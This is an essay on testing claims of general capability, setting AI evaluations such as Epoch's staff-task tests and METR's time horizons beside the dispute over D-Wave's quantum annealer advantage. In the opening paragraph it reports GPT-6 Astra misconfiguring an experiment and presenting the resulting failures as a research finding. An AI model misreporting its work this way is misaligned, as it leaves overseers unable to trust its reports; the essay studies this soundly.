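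Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning experiments and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The models did better on clearly defined work than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

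Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% on a task is still a failure, since they would send such work back to an employee. They also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense if the aim is to track what AI can't yet do, but it makes the profile look worse. If they had counted the charts as a twelfth task with full marks, an average of 65% would have risen to about 68%, and the number of automated tasks from zero to one.

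Epoch AI ran a second round in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The size of the gap is uncertain because Epoch AI used only a handful of tasks and graded them by hand.

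A low completion rate isn't always a sign of unevenness. The software company Rox tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks, and EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that most of the leading ones averaged 85 to 91% but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. If the averages count requirements met, a perfectly even system could produce such figures. For example, if each task has ten requirements and a system meets each one 89% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 31% of its tasks. Zhou and colleagues' volume scale picks up this effect. Rox's results include better evidence of unevenness, since completion was close to zero in one area, revenue operations.

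OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a wide spread of results in the company's own research work. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without human help on 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An overall rate would depend heavily on the mix of these two kinds of job. It would be 68% if four-fifths of the jobs were monitoring, and 36% if only one-fifth were.

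*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the 25% as a 75% failure rate. That is too harsh, since some of the jobs in that 75% may have succeeded after a person stepped in. The jobs were also not a random sample. OpenAI's researchers decide what to give the agents, and they may hand over routine monitoring but only the awkward parts of the serving code, or the reverse. The 54-point gap is too large to dismiss, but those choices may explain part of it.

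Tests by other organisations also show software engineering to be a relative weakness of OpenAI's models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering. Lee had found a milder version of the same dip in GPT-6 Astra. A dip that appears in two separate sets of tests is less likely to be due to chance. GDPx has only about 19 tasks per field, so its result for a single field would be rough. If the tasks were marked pass or fail, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points. GDPx also leaves out fields such as government and real estate, because its makers want to follow the work where the best models are most valuable. Ranking first on it is therefore not evidence about office work in general.

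### People are uneven too

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning general but uneven. The *Nature* essay's point that no person can do every cognitive task supports this description. A good tax lawyer may be hopeless at drawing and still have general intelligence.

Uneven results alone can't rule out general capability. System B scores above 90% on five kinds of office work, which very few employees could do. Measured by the number of fields mastered, it is more general than most people.

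But human unevenness causes less trouble because it is easier to predict. It mostly follows training, and an employer can use a job title or qualification to judge roughly what to expect. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2025 that a language model might solve very hard university mathematics and then get basic arithmetic wrong, which would be strange in a person. People also often, though not always, know when a task is beyond them. GPT-6 Astra's report on its own faulty experiment is an example of a failure that looks like a success. A firm that expects many such failures has to spend more on checking, though one example doesn't show how common they are.

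Testers could settle much of this by giving the same tasks to people and measuring each person's spread. Suppose they tested 200 office workers and found that the gap between a worker's scores on their best and worst kinds of work was typically 50 points, and exceeded 75 for only ten workers. System B, with a gap of 88 points, would then be more uneven than at least 95% of the workers. System A, with a gap of 8, would probably be more even than all of them. Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems beside a representative sample of adults, which would provide this kind of data.

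The standard also depends on whether the claim compares the system with one person or with a whole workforce. An office can employ a tax lawyer who draws badly because somebody else does the drawing. In the earlier test, Clerion 3 scored at least 95% in three departments but failed because it scored 55% in purchasing. The vendor can't excuse that score by saying an accountant would also do badly in purchasing, because the firm already has purchasing clerks. If the vendor had claimed only that Clerion 3 is as versatile as a typical employee, the same four scores would have been strong evidence for the claim.

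## Test whether performance holds on newer, harder and longer tasks

A capability profile covers only the tasks in the test. Customers will also give the system less familiar, harder or longer work, and they need to know how quickly its results get worse. Annealer researchers had the same question about problem size. The D-Wave Two held about 500 spins, while the largest Siemens scheduling problem needs 8,192 variables, so they cared more about how solution time grew with problem size than about any single time.

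Suppose a device is 100 times faster than a classical program on problems with 100 spins. The device's running time doubles with every 10 spins added, and the program's doubles with every 20. The device's advantage therefore halves with every 20 spins added, and the program catches up at about 233 spins. Someone who tested only 100-spin problems would choose the slower machine for problems larger than 233 spins.

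### How a fixed run length fakes a good trend

Short annealing runs seldom succeed and long ones waste time, so each problem size has a best run length. Suppose the best possible times at four sizes are 1, 4, 16 and 64, but the device always works in blocks of 16. Suppose also that the classical method it is compared with takes exactly as long as the device would if the operator could use the best run length at each size.

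| Problem size | Classical time | Device, at its best | Device, in blocks of 16 | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.06 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Third | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Largest | 64 | 64 | 64 | 1 |

The apparent speedup quadruples twice and then stops growing. If the chip could hold only problems of the three smaller sizes, a tester might expect the speedup to quadruple again at the next size, when it would not increase.

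Rønnow and colleagues produced this effect deliberately with two ordinary programs. When both used the best run length for each problem size, simulated quantum annealing fell further behind simulated annealing as problems grew. When they fixed simulated quantum annealing's runs at 10,000 steps, it seemed to catch up as problems grew. The D-Wave Two had the same problem, because even its shortest run was too long at every size they tested.

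This error makes the annealer's scaling look better than it is, so testers who don't know the best run length can show that an annealer scales badly but not that it scales well.

### Problems with a measurable best run length

Albash and Lidar were the first to get around this, in *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017). When successes are rare, time to solution is roughly the run length divided by the chance of success, so doubling the run length shortens it only if the chance of success more than doubles. If a 5-microsecond run succeeds 0.1% of the time and a 10-microsecond run 0.3%, time to solution falls from 5,000 microseconds to about 3,300. On earlier planted problems, longer runs on D-Wave's machines had never raised the chance of success enough to shorten time to solution.

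Albash and Lidar planted loops as Hen and colleagues had done, then added a small eight-qubit trap to a tenth of the chip's cells, chosen at random. With these traps, the chance of success rose steeply at first as runs got longer. On one of the largest problems, the D-Wave 2000Q did best with runs of 50 microseconds, well above its minimum of 5. Albash and Lidar could measure the best run length for the typical problem on grids from 12 by 12 to 16 by 16 cells.

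Over that range, the annealer's time grew more slowly than that of simulated annealing, with 95% confidence. But simulated quantum annealing scaled far better than the annealer, and the compass-needle model also beat it in almost every comparison. Both run on ordinary computers, so Albash and Lidar did not claim a quantum speedup. The problems may not have been very hard either, since the times fitted a polynomial better than an exponential. The result is modest, but unlike the earlier trends, this one is known to be real over the sizes measured.

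### Answers that are nearly the best

Many customers would accept an answer slightly worse than the best one. In *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*, Munoz Bauza and Lidar (2024) therefore counted a run as successful if its energy came within a chosen percentage, called the optimality gap, of the lowest possible energy. They also reduced errors by storing each spin in three qubits, coupling those to a fourth qubit so that they tended to take the same value, and taking a majority vote of the three.

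They fitted the time T taken on a problem with N spins to a power law, T = cN^α, where a lower exponent α means that time grows more slowly with N. For comparison, they used the general classical method described earlier, which flips clusters of spins in two copies of a problem.

| Optimality gap | α for the annealer | α for the classical method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| 1.25% | 1.15 | 1.87 |

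With a gap of 1%, a problem ten times larger takes the annealer 49 times as long and the classical method 85 times as long. The classical method scaled better with smaller gaps. With larger gaps, the error-corrected annealer solved the problems so quickly that even its shortest run, half a microsecond, might have been too long, so its scaling trend couldn't be trusted. Even at 1.25%, only the three largest problem sizes passed the check on run length. The error-corrected method's advantage is therefore limited to a narrow range of gaps, and the reported times exclude programming and readout.

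Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues (2025) challenged it in *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization*. They ran a different classical method, the simulated bifurcation machine, on the same problems. It replaces each spin with a particle that starts near the middle of a track. The program slowly makes the middle unstable, and the couplings push each particle to one side, which determines the spin's value. The program updates all the particles at once, which suits a graphics chip. With every overhead included, one chip matched the annealer's growth rate up to a gap of about 1%. At 1.25%, matching it required either using four chips or leaving out the overheads.

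They also ran their program on problems with up to 38,320 spins, which would need an annealer with at least 150,000 qubits. The exponents were much steadier on these than on the small problems, where overheads had distorted them. These results seriously weaken the claim of a quantum advantage, but they don't show how an annealer would perform at those sizes, because nobody has one that large.

In a further test on three-dimensional spin glasses, the annealer scaled better than the classical program when only annealing time was counted. With programming and readout included, its total time hardly grew with problem size. Pawłowski and colleagues didn't take this as evidence of good scaling, because the overheads were hiding the real trend.

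Better classical methods can also limit where an advantage is possible. Every method has to read the whole problem, so its running time must eventually grow at least in proportion to N. *Linear-time classical approximate optimization of cubic-lattice classical spin glasses* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a classical program reaches a gap of 0.9% in time proportional to N. No annealer could then scale better at gaps of 0.9% or above, so researchers would have to look for an advantage at smaller gaps.

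However, an algorithm whose running time grows slowly can still be impractical. Munoz Bauza and Lidar mention a classical algorithm for their own problems whose running time grows only in proportion to N, but its constant factor is so large that nobody could use it.

### Distance from familiar problems

AI tasks have no single measure of size equivalent to N, the problem size in the annealer tests. Three measures can be used instead: how far a task is from the system's training material, how difficult it is and how long it takes. Using them this way is an analogy, not an accepted standard.

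The simplest way to test a model on something other than its training material is to alter a known problem. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the GSM8K arithmetic problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In another test, they added irrelevant remarks to the problems. One problem asked how many kiwis a boy had after picking 44, then 58, then 88, and mentioned that five of them were small. Some models subtracted the five from the correct total of 190. OpenAI's o1-preview lost 17.5 points on problems with such remarks, and some smaller models lost far more.

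A drop like this suggests that a model is matching patterns, but an altered problem can also be harder in itself. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects better. It made a simple version of 279 difficult competition problems, in which the original method of solution still worked, and a hard version, in which a small change in wording meant that it didn't. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the hard versions, and some of its mistakes came from applying the old method anyway. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati and colleagues, 2025) changed only the variables and constants in university competition problems, which should leave the difficulty about the same. o1-preview's score fell from 41.9% to about 22% on the altered problems, which is harder to explain without memorisation.

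The altered problems may be harder than the originals, so testers can give both versions to people who haven't seen either. Suppose a system's score falls from 92% to 76% and people's scores fall from 80% to 70%. The altered problems are probably harder for everyone, and only about 6 of the system's 16 lost points need another explanation.

All these models are old. By 2026, testers could use problems with no published solution, such as the ten in First Proof. OpenAI's results on hundreds of open problems are also very difficult to explain as recall. But a new theorem can be very different from known answers and still resemble the kind of work developers train models on, so testers should vary both the problem and the kind of task.

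### Difficulty and the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models trained to reason at length. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. Near that point, the models also began to reason less, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Many readers took these results as proof that the models couldn't really reason.

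Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models had lost marks for not solving them. He also argued that the larger Hanoi solutions were too long to fit within the 64,000-token limit. When he asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models did well.

The complaint about the river crossings is clearly right, but the one about the token limit explains only part of the Hanoi result. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution would still fit within the limit, and some models were already failing at 8 to 10 disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiments. Models still stumbled at around eight disks even when they could give the moves a few at a time, but they solved river crossings with more than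 100 pairs of travellers once the puzzles were solvable.

Adding disks makes the solution much longer without making any single move much harder. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Accuracy collapses, although the model's ability at each move hasn't changed. Shojaee and colleagues mostly varied the length of the task, though they had meant to vary its difficulty. They also didn't test people, who would probably make mistakes too if they wrote out 1,023 moves by hand.

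A small, constant error rate per move doesn't explain all the results in "The Illusion of Thinking". One model solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a solvable river crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The paper suggests, plausibly, that larger river crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would mean the model failed because the puzzle was less like its training material.

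Meyerson and colleagues later solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They used a separate model call for each move and voting to catch mistakes. So the collapse was not a fixed limit on what language models could do. But people had divided up the work and supplied the strategy, and a system in an office would often have to do both itself.

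### Length and METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of length comes from METR, the testing organisation mentioned earlier. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors do the tasks, most of them in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

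p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%.

If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 90% of 53-minute tasks and 99% of tasks that take just under five minutes. An "eight-hour" model could be unreliable at half-hour jobs. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, which would require many more very short tasks to measure.

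Length also explains only part of what makes a task hard. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The latest figures come from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

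This growth across a series of models is good evidence that AI is improving quickly. To judge whether one model is general, we need to know how its own results fall as tasks get longer, and whether they fall the same way outside software.

The human task times used to calculate time horizons are rough. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January test suite and estimated the others. Its contractors also start without knowing the project, like new employees. If they need 20 minutes to get oriented, a task that takes an insider 10 minutes is recorded as 30 minutes, and an eight-hour task as 8 hours 20 minutes. This distorts the short end of the scale most, as a fixed annealing time does.

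The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is only about four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Some of the errors understate the models' horizons. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its average, which makes tasks look quicker than they are. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

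Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for these systems barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look faster than it was. It can't explain the recent growth, because GPT-5's horizon was already past 30 minutes in August 2025.

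METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics and code by checking its answers automatically, which is much harder for tasks like these. A week-long horizon on software is therefore weak evidence about week-long tasks whose results a program can't check.

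### Flat lines at the top and bottom

Easy tasks can make a system look robust because it has almost no room to fall. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how. Let α be 1, and let a system's capability exceed the difficulty of the easiest tasks by 5. Each further level is harder by 1:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 99% | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% |

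A vendor that tests only the first three levels will report a loss of 4 percentage points and may call the system robust, but three equal steps later the system fails half the tasks. An early warning is that the failure rate multiplies by about two and a half with each step between the first three levels. With 100 tasks per level, however, the tester would expect only about 1, 2 and 5 failures at those levels, too few to establish a trend.

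METR's own tests ran into this ceiling early in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Cotra writes that the model solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least sometimes, leaving only five that it never solved. By May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It has since added longer tasks.

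The opposite problem occurs when tasks are so hard that every system scores zero. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that result can't show whether the models were close or whether newer ones are improving. A critic who uses only such tasks will see no progress until most of it has already happened.

### How far to extend the line

Forecasts from these trends have been both too high and too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40. In March she concluded that her forecast was too cautious. By November the longest horizon was about a working week, although METR had changed its tasks since January.

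*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the opposite error. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a horizon for tidy software tasks as a forecast for research work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The comparison is also inexact, because Naam's figures for METR are estimates converted from scores on the Epoch index, and the companies' staff chose which jobs to give to AI.

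The annealer tests and these forecasts suggest a procedure, which AI evaluators have not adopted as a standard. Testers would vary one measure (distance, difficulty or length) and keep the others as constant as they can. They would give the same tasks to people and to the system, including tasks hard enough that the system often fails. They would then plot both success rates against that measure and compare how steeply they fall. Before the test, they would state how far beyond the measured range they will extrapolate. One doubling of length is a reasonable limit, though only a convention.

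Clerion 3's claim covers office tasks that take between half an hour and a day. Suppose the testers take 80 tasks of each of five lengths, with the same mix of departments at every length, and find these acceptance rates:

| Time staff usually need | Clerion 3 | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 89% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 90% |

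For Clerion 3, the ratio of accepted to rejected work halves each time the task length doubles, from about 16 to 1 down to 1 to 1. For staff, it falls by only about a sixth each time. Clerion 3 therefore has a weakness with long tasks that people don't share. If staff had got worse at the same rate, the cause might have been that the longer tasks were badly specified. A vendor that had tested nothing over an hour would have missed this weakness. If the trend continues for one more doubling, about 33% of work on two-day tasks would be accepted, but the results don't support any estimate for a month-long project.

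A firm might try to avoid the problem by having a clerk split each four-hour task into two halves. If Clerion 3 has an independent 80% chance of getting each half right, it will get both right 64% of the time, which is no better than its 67% success rate on the whole task. Splitting helps only if the clerk checks the first half and has any mistakes fixed before the second half begins. The cost of that work counts towards the $50 budget.

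## Get the claim tested by others, and put a date on the verdict

D-Wave's latest claim to have outperformed classical computers depends on extrapolating much further than one doubling. In March 2025 its physicists and their collaborators reported in *Science* that an annealer had simulated magnetic materials in minutes. They estimated that a leading supercomputer would need nearly a million years to match it on the largest problems. Nobody can run a computer that long to check, so other physicists tested the claim by writing better software. Within 18 months they had matched much of what the annealer did, but not all of it.

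### A million years, by one method

In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* (2024), the preprint of the *Science* paper, King, Nocera and colleagues used the annealer for simulation rather than optimisation. They weakened the magnetic field within about 7 to 20 nanoseconds, usually too fast for the spins to settle into the ground state, and measured how often each final arrangement occurred. Abel and colleagues point out that such results concern the simulation of quantum physics and do not show that an annealer solves hard optimisation problems. Even complete success in simulation would therefore not help Siemens schedule its factories.

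King and colleagues scored each simulation by its correlations. The correlation between two spins is the average of their product over many runs, so it is +1 if they always agree, −1 if they never do and 0 if they are unrelated. If c is the simulated correlation for a pair and r is the reference value, the error over all pairs is

ε = √( Σ(c − r)² / Σr² )

Suppose three pairs have reference correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, and a simulation gives 0.63, 0.28 and −0.2. The error is √(0.0013/0.49), or about 5%.

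The team used four main types of lattice: a square grid rolled into a cylinder, a cubic lattice, a diamond lattice and a "biclique", in which every site in one half connects to every site in the other. In the cubic and biclique lattices, each site is a tightly coupled pair of spins.

For small lattices, the reference values came from a classical method called matrix product states, which stores the quantum state as a chain of tables of numbers. Larger tables make the method more accurate, with no fixed limit, but doubling their size makes the calculation take eight times as long. The size needed to match the annealer grew exponentially with the area of a cut through the middle of the lattice. King and colleagues extended this trend to the largest lattices, which had several hundred spins. In D-Wave's podcast episode *Quantum computing for computational advantage*, King explains that they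 had a small share of the Frontier supercomputer and scaled up from that to the whole machine. The annealer took about 20 minutes.

The million-year figure is an estimate for one classical method. King and colleagues also tried two others, one that arranges the tables in the shape of the lattice and one that uses neural networks. Both did badly on slower runs even for small square lattices, so the team had no reliable trend to extrapolate. Their wider conclusion, that no known method could match the annealer in a reasonable time, depended partly on how well they had used those two methods.

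On lattices too large for reference values, the researchers compared the annealer's results with the theory of phase transitions, which predicts an exponent linking the speed of the change to the size of the lattice. The annealer's exponents were close to the predicted ones. This is good evidence that the machine was still following quantum physics, though it does not check individual correlations.

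A year before the main rebuttal, King and colleagues also published the standard a rival would have to meet. The rival would have to match the annealer on every type of lattice where reference values exist, and reproduce the predicted scaling up to the largest sizes.

### The first rebuttal and D-Wave's reply

A team from Boston University and the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, wrote the rebuttal, *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (Tindall, Mello and colleagues, 2025). They also arranged their tables in the shape of the lattice, but combined them with belief propagation, an algorithm from the 1980s. For each link between two tables, the program keeps a short summary of the rest of the network. It recalculates each summary from the neighbouring ones until they stop changing. The method is exact for a network without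 loops. Real lattices have loops, so the team corrected for them when calculating the correlations.

Their errors were lower than the annealer's on the cylinder and diamond lattices and similar on the cubic one. For a fixed annealing time, the amount of computation grew only in proportion to the number of spins. *Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026), a review of such disputes, reports that simulating a 50-spin diamond lattice took several days with matrix product states and about an hour with the new method on the same kind of processor.

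In Scientific American's *Controversial 'Quantum Advantage' Claim Made by Computing Firm D-Wave*, King called this work "a subset of what we did". The following month he and his colleagues published a *Comment on* the preprint that listed what was missing:

- It had no results for biclique lattices, where each site has so many connections that the method becomes impractical.
- Its three-dimensional lattices had at most 54 spins, while the annealer had simulated up to 567.
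- Its couplings were multiples of 1/128 between −1 and +1. King and colleagues had also used couplings of exactly +1 or −1, which make correlations spread faster.
- It calculated correlations between two spins, but not the four-spin correlations used in the scaling test.

They added that they had never claimed the square lattices were out of classical reach.

These objections are fair, and the last item on the list is more important than it may seem. The method took 15.5 seconds of processor time to compute one two-spin correlation in a 50-spin diamond lattice. A 567-spin lattice has about 4.3 billion groups of four spins. At the same rate, computing all their correlations for 300 problem instances would take over 600,000 processor-years, even though the work grows only as a power of the number of spins. King and colleagues conceded that a faster way might exist, such as sampling whole arrangements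 of spins, as the annealer does.

Their reply also cited cubic simulations that they had extended to 3,367 spins on a newer machine after the preprint appeared. This was a new claim with a later date, so it could not count against the rebuttal. If a rebuttal had to cover everything a vendor did afterwards, the vendor could avoid refutation indefinitely by building a larger machine each year.

### Using the annealer to check its rival

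Nocera, Raymond and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor*, turned the comparison round. The authors, several of them from D-Wave, wanted to know how accurate belief propagation was on cubic lattices with 128 spins, for which they had no reference values. They used the annealer's results instead. If the two methods' errors are independent, their squares add up, so the classical error can be estimated from

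(classical error)² ≈ (difference between the methods)² − (annealer's error)²

If the methods differ by 13% and the annealer's error is 5%, the classical error is about 12%.

Tindall and colleagues expected their errors to shrink on larger cubic lattices, because the shortest loops would disappear. Nocera and colleagues found that as the lattices grew from 54 to 128 spins, the error stayed about the same in one set of problems and rose in another, where the couplings were +1 or −1. The classical method also got worse much faster than the annealer as runs became longer.

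This calculation assumes that the annealer's error is the same at 128 spins as at 54, where it could be measured. That is plausible, since the error stayed level on square lattices with up to 90 spins. But the annealer's accuracy on lattices too large to check is part of the dispute. The evidence is stronger for couplings of +1 or −1, where the classical method was clearly worse than the annealer at sizes with reference values.

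### "Overturned" and "stands"

*Science* published the Flatiron work in May 2026, with new results for large diamond lattices. The Simons Foundation, the institute's parent organisation, announced it under the title *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions*, and mentioned that Tindall had done many of the first calculations on a laptop. Five days later, D-Wave (2026) replied in a statement headed "D-Wave's Quantum Supremacy Result Stands", arguing that overturning the result would require "reproducing the full scope of our demonstration", including the hardest cases.

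Whether that demand is reasonable depends on the claim. If D-Wave says that its machine beats classical computers on all four types of lattice, a classical method that wins on one type refutes the claim. If D-Wave says only that its machine wins on at least one type, a rival has to match it on all four to refute the claim.

The May announcement that the result had been overturned went too far, because D-Wave was defending the weaker claim and the Flatiron method did not yet cover biclique lattices. But "stands" was misleading too, because the set of problems on which the annealer was ahead had shrunk. King and colleagues had acknowledged this in 2025, when they wrote that the classical advances "narrow the parameter space". A more accurate heading would have been that a smaller version of the claim still stood. Both organisations had an interest in the results they announced, and D-Wave's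 shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange.

The same reasoning applies to claims about AI. If a rival model beats a vendor's model at one of 12 kinds of work, that result refutes the claim that the vendor's model is better than every rival at each of the 12, but not the claim that no single rival matches it at all 12.

### The gap closes further

Classical simulation reached the biclique lattices a month after D-Wave's statement, in Sels (2026), *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses*. Sels, who had also worked on the Flatiron paper, replaced each qubit with a classical arrow. The arrow starts in a partly random direction that imitates quantum uncertainty, then turns according to classical equations, and the program averages over many runs. The method resembles the compass-needle model from the 2014 dispute and needs little enough computation to handle tens of thousands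 of spins.

Sels obtained a scaling exponent of 5.96, where theory predicts 6, and he used the four-spin measurements that the Flatiron team had lacked. He could check his results exactly only on networks of 8, 12 and 16 spins. On those networks, his results correlated over 99% with the exact values for short and medium runs and somewhat less for long ones, and the agreement improved as the networks grew. He also left out the pairing of spins at each site, which he reasonably regards as a feature of D-Wave's chip and not of the problem, so he solved a slightly different problem from King and colleagues.

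In July, Krinitsin, Alert and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation"*, re-examined a neural network, one of the classical methods that had failed in the original paper. King and colleagues had estimated the network's correlations from a million samples. Random error in such an estimate is about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001, and many correlations between distant spins are smaller than that, so part of the apparent failure was sampling noise. When Krinitsin and colleagues allowed for this noise, the neural network had a lower error than the annealer. They showed this only for a single square lattice and runs of at most 7 nanoseconds, so it hardly changes the overall result, but it does show why the people who make a claim should not be the only ones to test the competing methods.

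Wiersema, a co-author of the original D-Wave study who now works at the Flatiron Institute, aimed in his September paper for a correlation error below 5% on all four types of lattice, at both 7 and 20 nanoseconds. He reports errors comparable to the annealer's wherever reference values exist, although the larger cubic lattices were difficult. On a 72-spin biclique without reference values, his results differed from the annealer's by about 7.6%. The work in the most computationally demanding step of his method grows as the sixth power of the number of spins, so doubling the number of spins multiplies that work by 64. Wiersema thanks two of the July comment's authors for finding a flaw in an earlier version of his simulations.

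| Lattice | Best classical results | What they leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Square cylinder | Tindall and colleagues had lower errors than the annealer | King and colleagues never claimed this type |
| Diamond | Tindall and colleagues had lower errors, and reproduced the scaling on large lattices | Couplings of +1 or −1, and four-spin correlations |
| Cubic | Tindall and colleagues, and Wiersema, came close to the annealer on small lattices | Large lattices, and couplings of +1 or −1 |
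| Biclique | Sels reproduced the scaling, and Wiersema matched two-spin correlations | Couplings of +1 or −1, and the paired version of the scaling test |

In October, Quantum Frontiers' *Even sampling from a quantum spin glass* (2026) reported strong evidence against an exponential quantum advantage for another spin-glass problem. This result doesn't change the table, though someone could easily cite the title against D-Wave. The work concerns a spin glass at a steady temperature, while D-Wave simulated a rapid change, and it depends on an unproven conjecture.

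As of 5 December 2026, classical methods have matched the annealer's two-spin correlations on small examples of all four types of lattice, and on some large ones. None of the calculations described here matches them on large cubic lattices with couplings of +1 or −1. The annealer also remains far faster than Wiersema's method. It therefore still has an advantage over the classical methods tried so far, but a much smaller one than the advantage announced in March 2025.

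### Name the methods and date the verdict

A claim to have beaten classical computers is easier to test if it names the classical methods used for comparison. UBC Quantum Matter Institute's *Research achieves major milestone in quantum annealing*, an announcement by a partner in the study, says that the simulation "would take nearly one million years using the supercomputer". A reader would assume that this covered any program the supercomputer could run. D-Wave's statement of May 2026 says that the million years refers to one method, matrix product states.

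A list also shows what nobody has tried. Google published results from an experiment called Quantum Echoes in 2025 and compared it with several classical methods, but not with belief propagation. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) tested that method and reports that it failed. This result strengthens Google's claim, so vendors can also benefit from independent testing.

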